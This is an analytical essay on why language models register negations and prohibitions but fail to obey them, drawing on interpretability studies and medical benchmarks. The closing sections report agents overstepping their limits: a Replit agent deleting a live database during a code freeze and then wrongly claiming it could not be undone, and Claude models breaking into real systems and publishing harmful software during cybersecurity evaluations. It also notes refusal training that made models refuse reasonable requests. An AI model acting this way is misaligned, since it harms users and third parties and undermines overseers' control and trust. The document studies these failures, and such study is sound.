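Common advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) gives a small example. The designers wanted a physics agent that asks students questions without praising their answers. When they gave it a list of forbidden phrases, it praised students more. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that replies to right and wrong answers must be indistinguishable. None of the 16 replies in the next test contained praise. The designers introduced the principle and the openings together, so either could have been responsible, and with only 16 replies, the true rate of praise could still be well above zero.

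Li, Sun and colleagues had a separate model with 2 billion parameters look at the scene and reword each negated command as a positive one for π0.5. Success on negated commands rose from 2.60% to 55.70%, but success on positive commands fell from 92.77% to 71.58%, presumably because the rewording model sometimes spoiled commands that were already clear. With rewording, the robot succeeded on 94% of commands that excluded an object by an attribute, but on only 25.5% of those that involved a comparison between objects. A positive command can evidently work very well if it names the right object, and a more capable model might reword commands more reliably.

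The tests by Zhan and colleagues are better evidence for short, direct orders than for positive wording in general. Their positive order beat most of the negative versions on word counts, but it lost much of its advantage when the number came at the end, and it did worst of all on JSON. The best wording may also differ between models, since Claude Sonnet did slightly better on the keyword task with a negative version.

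Many prohibitions also have no exact positive equivalent. "Do not email customers" leaves an agent free to do anything else. "Send your drafts to the manager" is easier to act on, but it doesn't clearly forbid the agent from also emailing customers. A developer could use both instructions, so that the agent has something to do instead of emailing the customer.

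## What happens inside models when words and expectations conflict

If a robot is told to take any food except the chips and picks up the chips anyway, the word "except" may have had no effect on the model that controls it, or too weak an effect to change the choice. An observer can't tell these cases apart, but a developer would treat them differently. Clearer wording might help if the word had no effect, but if the effect was too weak, the developer has to strengthen it or weaken whatever opposes it.

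Researchers can sometimes find out which it was by examining a model's internal activity. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers and revises it in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and feed-forward networks then process each word's numbers separately. After the last layer, the numbers for the prompt's last word determine what the model writes next.

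The simplest method is to compare these lists of numbers for different sentences. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a sentence from its numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, although the model may never use it.

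To find out what a model uses to produce an answer, researchers have to interfere with it. They can switch a component off and see whether the answers get better or worse. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy a component's activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In a related method, steering, they work out how the model's activity differs on average between two kinds of prompt and add that difference to its activity. Such experiments give evidence about causes, but a model may also fail just because the interference has put it in a state it never normally reaches.

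### Who did what to whom

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained only to predict words represent thematic roles. They used BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all older models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses it. Across 94 such sets, all four models represented the reversed sentence as more similar to the original, whereas people rated the sentence describing the same event as more similar.

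Grammatical form therefore affected the models' overall representations more than the roles did. But cosine similarity summarises the whole list of numbers, and a small part of the list could be enough to answer a question about roles. Denning and colleagues looked for such a part with probes. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 grammatical structures, and trained the probes to judge whether two sentences had the same giver. Most of the probes were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

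Attention heads carried more information about the roles. In BERT, the only model whose heads the researchers tested, a probe using a single head was right 79% of the time. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most of the structures. But the researchers didn't switch the head off, so they don't know whether BERT relies on it. Both people in each sentence were equally likely to be the agent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the grammar makes the less likely person the agent.

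A model can answer correctly even if its overall representation encodes the roles only weakly. Newer models such as o3-mini got nearly all the questions about cocktails and bartenders right.

### A "not" that registers but is outweighed

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six base models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt was paired with a version that had "indeed" in place of "not". The researchers chose one answer for each version, such as "dog" for "not" and "frog" for "indeed", and recorded which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. They used 162 questions in four wordings.

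| Model | "Indeed" prompts correct | "Not" prompts correct | Shifted in the right direction | "Not" prompts correct, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

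Scores near 50% on the "not" prompts look more like guessing than ignoring the word. A model that ignored "not" would prefer "frog" in both versions and get only about 5% of the "not" prompts right.

The figures for shifts in the right direction measure whether "not" had any effect. Zhou and colleagues call this measure sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the odds of "dog" over "frog" were higher with "not" than with "indeed". In an invented example, a model gives "frog" 200 times the probability of "dog" after "indeed" and 4 times after "not". Changing the word has cut the odds of "frog" over "dog" to a fiftieth, but the model still answers "frog" because other influences outweigh the effect of "not".

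Sensitivity counts a shift of any size, and "indeed" may have made "frog" more likely, so the figures above 95% don't show that "not" had a strong effect. The experiments that switched off attention give better evidence of a conflict inside the models. From a chosen layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues stopped the end of the prompt from drawing information from any earlier word except an empty marker at the start. Accuracy on the "not" prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, with little loss on the others. The researchers attribute the errors to "shortcut attention heads", which promote words that often occur near "amphibian" whether or not the sentence negates it.

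The true improvement may be a little smaller, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention seems to be only part of the problem.

In Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could detect the "not" from the model's activity at the negated phrase by the fourth layer. Around layer 14, attention carried the combined meaning of the "not" and the phrase to the end of the prompt. Switching attention off there made accuracy much worse, but switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy.

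Zhou and colleagues also checked which words the activity in the middle layers made more likely. These words included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A language model acting as a judge found such words for more than 80% of the prompts, and found that words related to the original idea had become less likely for more than 30%. The researchers conclude that models mostly construct a meaning for the negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original one. The 80% figure may be too high, because the judge could pick from the top ten words at each of nine layers.

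In intermediate versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on the "not" prompts dropped sharply early in base training, then rose again and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the drop suggests that OLMo-2 learned to give a word's usual associate before it learned to give "not" enough weight. None of the six models had been through instruction tuning, so text prediction can evidently produce this shortcut without it.

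### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models on negated questions about facts, fictional worlds and images. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and counted how often the answer stayed the same:

| Model | Repeated its original answer |
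|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

When the models changed their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. The six open models tended to repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied. Models also had default answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 comparisons, models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their default.

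People would probably find "What is not the capital of Spain?" unnatural, because almost any answer is correct. Another question in the dataset, "What is never the color of the clean shirt?", is even stranger. Yoon and colleagues used a language model to screen the questions for grammar and clarity, and told it to ignore how natural they sounded. Three of them checked a sample by the same criteria, but nobody tested how people would answer the questions.

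Noisy-channel inference gives a reason to answer "Madrid". Suppose people want to ask for a capital 10,000 times as often as for something that isn't one, and a stray "not" gets into the ordinary question once in 1,000 times. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the "not" is a mistake. Comparing the four kinds of negation would help test this explanation. Hardly anyone types "by no means" by accident, so a model that was correcting slips should repeat its answer less often after those words than after "n't".

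The rates of 37% to 71% are therefore a poor estimate of how often models disobey prohibitions. "Name a city other than Madrid" would be a fairer test, since a user might really want that.

### How a model replaces an answer

Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 12B, using questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer in response to "not". The effect of "not" first reached words such as "the capital of" and then the end of the prompt, where it changed the model's activity in a similar way whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average change from that activity restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

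In later layers, this change caused some attention heads to draw less information from the word "Spain", which made the model less likely to retrieve "Madrid". Other heads strengthened the general category of cities. Certain neurons, which are single units in the feed-forward networks, raised the likelihood of particular answers such as "Paris", and they tended to raise the same ones whichever answer the model had to avoid. The model apparently makes "Madrid" less likely and a default answer more likely, rather than identifying "Madrid" and then picking something else. This fails if the change is too small or if the default is the answer to avoid.

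The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. One head's weight on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successes and from 38% to 17% in failures. When the researchers doubled the changes in the selected neurons, the model still repeated its answer in 59% of the failed cases, so these neurons don't fully explain the failures. The measurements also don't explain why "not" had such a small effect. The model may have treated the word as a probable slip.

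Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late attention that promotes the usual answer, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. These accounts are compatible, because a model repeats its answer whenever support for it exceeds opposition. Yoon and colleagues also think that people, unlike models, use the original answer to work out what to exclude. However, they ran no experiment on people, and the brain studies they cite disagree about how people process negation.

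Their remedy is to train the model to respond more strongly to negation when it is more confident. They compare the scores that the model gives each possible answer with and without "not", and enlarge the difference:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

Suppose the model gives Madrid 10 and Paris 6 for the ordinary question, and Madrid 8 and Paris 7 for the negated one, so it still answers "Madrid". With β = 2, the target scores are Madrid 6 and Paris 8. The method uses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead by a set fraction of the original lead. Madrid originally led by 4, so if the fraction is a half, Paris must lead by 2, and β = 2 is just enough. The researchers then train the model to match the target scores while penalising changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

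After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 96.6% of negated questions from the source used in training, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of those from five other sources, up from 46.9%. Its average score on four general tests fell by less than half a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did about as well on these measures, but it made the model give the same answer to almost every negated question of a given kind, which worked badly when that answer was the one to avoid.

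Even the new method had trouble with such questions. In one breakdown, the model changed its answer 40.2% of the time when the original answer was also the one it favoured, and 67.1% of the time otherwise. Both figures are lower than the overall rates, so the breakdown probably covers a different set of questions.

### Words a model must not use

An order not to use a certain word is a more natural request. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested such orders on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with instruction tuning. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction banned that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times. The main predictor of failure was how likely the model had been to use the word without the ban, a probability called P₀:

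P(uses the word) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve predicts that the model will use a banned word about 5% of the time if it would hardly ever have used it without the ban, and 45% of the time if it would always have used it. Even when the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time, the ban reduced its use to 44%. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Many of the prompts left the model without a good way to comply. The screening favoured questions with one clear answer, so a model told to answer in one word without writing "Paris" often had to say something false or unhelpful. Some failures could reflect a tendency to answer correctly rather than follow the instruction. Banning a word that has a good synonym would be a fairer test.

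The ban made the forbidden word more likely in only 27% of failures, and also in 13% of successes. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The paper's first version, from January 2026, lacked this comparison with successes. For the corrected version, the researcher reran every experiment and rejected the attention pattern as a cause of the failures.

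Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. For words that the model was very likely to use, feed-forward networks in the final layer pushed towards the forbidden word in both cases, but more strongly in failures, while attention pushed slightly against it. To test whether this late activity mattered, the researcher copied activity from a run without the ban into a run with it. In successes, copying it at the final layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. In failures, the copied activity lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely. That average may not describe typical failures, since the test sample included extra cases from the rarer kinds of prompt.

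Zhou and colleagues found that late attention promoted the wrong answer. Here, late attention weakly opposed the forbidden word, and most of the promotion came from the feed-forward networks. The models and tasks differed, so there may be no single "shortcut component" that a developer could remove from every model.

### Why believable arguments look valid

Belief bias also appears in models' internal activity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* examined ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the average activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. They treated the difference as a "validity direction" and calculated a "truth direction" in the same way from the model's judgements of single statements.

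In the two models that the paper discusses most, the validity and truth directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. The validity direction had little in common with the directions for two other yes-or-no judgements, so the answer format alone didn't explain the overlap. Adding the truth direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. Models whose directions overlapped more also tended to show more belief bias.

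Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias. The scores for Qwen2.5-32B were:

| Argument | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |

This is a better test of written reasoning than the earlier one, which also told models to answer in one word. The two directions overlapped about as much after the model reasoned as before, so the overlap doesn't make biased answers inevitable. Perhaps the model works through the logic in its written steps before it has to give a verdict.

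In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the bias by adjusting the internal activity of eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The best fixed adjustment raised the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 58% to 74% and removed most of its bias, but fixed adjustments did not help two of the other models. The adjustment was meant to move activity towards the pattern seen in correct answers, yet two of the six models that improved did best when the researchers moved them the opposite way. It may therefore have worked partly by changing how readily a model said "valid". Varying the adjustment for each argument helped some of the models that had not responded, raising accuracy by up to 15 points.

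Reasoning models make a similar error when they check solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models judged whether the reasoning in a solution was valid. The researchers took solutions with bad reasoning but a correct final number, and copied in the internal activity that a wrong number produces. This moved the models' internal activity closer to a verdict of "invalid", so the correct number had been making the bad reasoning look better.

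### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

If sentences with a certain grammatical pattern nearly always concern one subject in the training data, a model may use the pattern to guess what the user wants. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

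To test whether training can cause this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model then correctly completed 94% of pairs such as Paris and France in the familiar pattern. It still got 93% right when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, but only 40% when they used a pattern from another subject. Results for the two smaller models were similar. Random words in the familiar pattern lowered accuracy to 13% to 24%.

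The drop to 40% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers deliberately used vague sentences, such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words would not reveal the subject. This made the pattern the model's main clue that it should name a country. A model that relied on the pattern had learned correctly from the data, and it had few other clues when the pattern changed. The result with opposites is more troubling, because those words did carry a meaning and the model mostly ignored it.

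Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with close rewordings of some prompts and 48% with rewordings of others. But they had sorted the prompts by whether the model got the original wording right, so some of this gap was inevitable. GPT-4o showed a similar gap. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm that the model trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

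They found that these associations can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, which gives developers a safety reason to vary the sentence patterns in their training data.

The controlled experiment shows that a shortcut can come from an unintended pattern in the data. The same could happen with instructions. If nearly every request of a certain form in the training data is for a finished task, a model might learn to finish the task whenever it sees that form, even when the user has included a word asking it to stop.

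### From small models to the largest ones

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Such experiments require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for the largest commercial models. Yoon and colleagues could only observe the answers of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Both models often repeated their original answers, but the cause could differ from the one in Gemma.

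Causal results don't always carry over even between small models. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the effect of negation at one chosen layer in each model, the original answer came back much more often in the two Gemma models tested this way, somewhat more often in Qwen3.5 and no more often in Llama 3.1. Other layers worked better in some models, but the effect was still much weaker in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that some models, when asked to confirm what a person believes, instead check whether the belief is true. Reducing attention to the belief partly corrected this in one model but had small, mixed or no effects in eight others.

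The same heads and layers are therefore unlikely to be involved in a much larger model. The general finding that a word can register and still be outweighed has better support, because it appeared in several model families and on different tasks. The problem may be less common in larger models. Gemma 3 repeated its answer in 61% of cases with 4 billion parameters and 37% with 27 billion, but three sizes of one model are not enough to establish a trend.

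Most of the experiments also measured short, immediate answers, while the strongest models usually reason before they act. Written reasoning nearly removed belief bias in some of the small models. But it made Qwen3-32B worse at altered puzzles, even though its reasoning reflected the changed condition more often. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will base its answer on a word it has registered.

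A developer with access to a model's probabilities can test a particular instruction directly. If the instruction is to stop when a backup fails, the developer could measure how likely the model is to continue after a failed backup, both with the instruction in the prompt and without it. If the instruction lowers that probability from 99% to 60%, it has affected the model, but the model would still continue more often than not.

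## Medical tests and incidents with software agents

A doctor who gives an unusual patient the usual treatment can do serious harm. Medical researchers have therefore altered familiar cases and exam questions to see whether models notice the changes. Some of these tests work like the altered riddles, but others mainly measure how readily a model goes along with its user.

### Ethics cases with the conflict removed

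In a well-known ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues rewrote it so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal, according to a July 2025 announcement by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system that took part in the study. The researchers also altered a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on an injured boy because "he's my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The new version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

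These errors look like plausibility shortcuts based on famous examples. Eagerness to please is a poor explanation, because the user gave no sign of wanting the old answer. But the announcement doesn't name the models or report how many of their answers were wrong, so it is evidence only that such errors occur.

### Exam questions without the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first. The table gives the results for three of the models:

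| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost the most.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both versions. That seems too strict, because a model can answer the original question by finding one option better than the others, but to choose "none" it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. This can be difficult when a question asks for the best next step. Also, no doctors took the altered test for comparison.

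A model could also depend on recognising the right option without having memorised the exam. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, although some of that drop may come from questions that make little sense without a list. They also asked models to reconstruct questions from the options alone. The strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, but their accuracy did not fall much on the rest, so memory of particular questions seems to explain little of their scores.

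In *CLEAR*, a larger follow-up, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on exam questions and on complex real cases from a medical journal. On the real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" only about half the time when it was the right answer, and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" (25%) and "I need assistance" (20%) even less often in the same situation. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports a substantial drop for nearly all models when no option was correct.

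Guo and colleagues think that pattern matching can't be the whole explanation, because the wording of the last option made such a difference. They suspect that training on human ratings makes models reluctant to withhold an answer. But they didn't compare models before and after that training, and the three wordings don't mean the same thing. A model that has ruled out every listed diagnosis can truthfully choose "None of the Above", but if it knows the right diagnosis, "I don't know" would be false.

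If models were taking a plausibility shortcut, their wrong answers should tend to be the option that most resembles the missing answer or the most typical diagnosis. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close each wrong option was to the right one, but their results show that models often fail to reject a bad set of options, which matters for patients whatever the reason.

### Paired cases with different diagnoses

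A test closer to the matched pairs used for the car wash comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. They built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the evidence that decides between two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Their main measure resembles the failure rate that Farajidizaji and Raina used for reversed instructions:

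bias trap rate = P(old diagnosis on the altered case | correct diagnosis on the original case)

The paper also reports how often models got both cases right, so one can work out what happened to the pairs in which a model diagnosed the original correctly:

| Model | Original cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to the right one | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
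| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

When GPT-5 got the altered case wrong, it gave the old diagnosis nearly three-quarters of the time. Random mistakes among 49 diseases would rarely produce that result, and the user had not suggested either disease. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%.

Even so, a general expectation wouldn't always favour the old diagnosis. The researchers chose original cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, and the altered cases kept most of the symptoms. A model that overlooked the new evidence would tend to keep the old diagnosis even if it had no preference for common illnesses. But the errors clustered in diseases such as pulmonary embolism, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as flu and anxiety, so a preference for common illnesses probably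 contributed.

GPT-5 ignored the deciding evidence in more than 35% of its errors. In the rest, it acknowledged the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away. This second kind of error is a different problem from ignoring the evidence, and it also occurred in the models that mentioned a puzzle's altered condition and then solved the usual version.

### False claims in the user's request

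Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other rests on a false premise. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with such requests about 50 pairs of generic and brand names. Earlier work by the group had shown that all five could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with every request, and Llama 3 8B complied with 94%. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 42% of the time.

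The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 62% of the requests and GPT-4 rejected 64%. When also told to recall the facts about the drugs, both rejected 94% and gave the right reason.

Telling the models that they could refuse gave them no information about drugs, so the large effect suggests that they had been complying with requests they could have recognised as false. But permission to refuse also hints that something may be wrong with the request, like the warning that helped GPT-3 catch false assumptions. Without that hint, the models may have trusted the question, as people usually can, rather than tried to flatter the user. Asking neutrally whether the two drugs differ in safety would help separate these explanations. If a model still invented a difference,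 it could not be agreeing with the user, who had expressed no opinion.

Training on 300 examples of refusals raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate for false requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a trained Llama 3 8B complied with 12 of 20. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

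In other medical tests, models make errors by following the prompt instead of the medical knowledge they learned in training. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that adding misleading context to medical questions lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which nine models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A plausibility shortcut would have protected the models from these errors, since the usual medical answer was correct.

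### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database of business contacts during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. Replit later recovered the data, as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports.

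The best-known details come from the agent's own account. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". But Lemkin had asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware. An apology is the usual reply to such a question, and a model can write one without any record of why it issued the command. The agent also wrote that the deletion could not be undone, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described how to restore a database to an earlier state. If the agent was wrong about something so easy to check, its description of its own motives is weak evidence of why it deleted the database.

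At least four explanations are possible. The agent may have misread the freeze, perhaps by assuming that a ban on code changes didn't cover data. It may have lost track of the instruction during a long project. It may have registered the freeze but been influenced more by the immediate task. Or it may have knowingly disregarded the instruction. The published screenshots aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, because they mostly show what the agent wrote afterwards.

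An investigator would need the exact text that the model received just before it issued the command, along with any reasoning it wrote at that point. They could then run the model many times from the same point, in a copy of the project, with the instruction changed:

| Explanation | Evidence in the record | Expected result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | The reasoning treats data as exempt from the freeze | Naming the database in the freeze prevents most deletions |
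| Lost in a long context | The freeze is missing, shortened or far back | Repeating the same words just before the decision prevents most deletions |
| Outweighed by the task | The freeze is present, but the reasoning concentrates on finishing | The freeze makes deletion less common, and an approved way to stop reduces it further |
| Knowingly set aside | The reasoning mentions the freeze and gives a reason to ignore it | Deletions continue under a clear, recent freeze, and fall when the stated reason no longer applies |

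No single row would be conclusive. Repeating the freeze instruction could work by reminding the model or by adding emphasis, so the investigator should also repeat an unrelated instruction. They should also run the model without any freeze. If it deletes the database equally often with and without the freeze, the freeze has no effect at that point.

For the "resourceful" agent that installed a forbidden tool, a conflict between the general encouragement and the ban is a more natural explanation than misreading. Rerunning the agent without the encouragement, but with the ban and everything else unchanged, would test this.

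### Models told that they were in a simulation

Far more detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts hadn't said which systems were off limits, so these were not clear cases of breaking an explicit restriction. The incidents also differ from plausibility shortcuts because the prompts had created the expectation of a simulation, and the models held to it despite contrary evidence.

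Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that September that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed, and now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.

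The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Only 1% of the model's actions during the run were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to judge whether the evidence was real, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run often didn't address this. The copies also didn't see the earlier context, including the statement that everything was simulated, which gave the original model a legitimate reason for some doubt that the evidence was real.

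Anthropic got better evidence by rerunning the model from just before it committed to its plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

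In another set of reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the reminder had appeared:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The model nearly always followed the same words when they came last, so misreading can't explain this pattern. Three turns also seem too few for an instruction to get lost. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, so the model's input would have shown it carrying on as if the reminder didn't apply. Replacing those turns with unrelated text of the same length would show whether momentum or distance mattered more.

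The other models' reruns point to different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a misunderstanding of the task probably contributed. An internal research model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. Anthropic described this in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

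Pressure to finish the task seems to have affected the research model too. In one set of reruns, Anthropic told the model that it could end a faulty exercise without penalty, and it ended the exercise every time, soon after its assigned target shut down.

It is harder to show that a model knowingly set its doubts aside. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text and found, in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation, signs that the model thought the situation was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

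### Why incidents give neither a rate nor a cause

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times an agent faced a similar choice and obeyed. Nobody has this figure for code freezes, and a freeze that an agent respects doesn't make the news. In July, Anthropic reported break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a useful failure rate, because many of the runs may never have reached an open connection or given the agent a reason to use one, and the search had missed the fourth incident.

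The company later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These figures are so much higher because every run put the model in a difficult position. A business can't use them to estimate how often an agent will break a rule during ordinary work.

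A single run also can't show what the model would have done if its instructions had been different. Anthropic could investigate this because it had the full transcripts and could edit and rerun them, which Lemkin could not do from his screenshots. Even so, it found no single root cause in the models' training. Its reruns often started from transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving, and other language models graded many of the results. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for itself.

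Incidents are better evidence of the harm failures can do. Lemkin lost access to his contacts for a time, and Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Incidents can also reveal situations that testers had overlooked. Before these break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.
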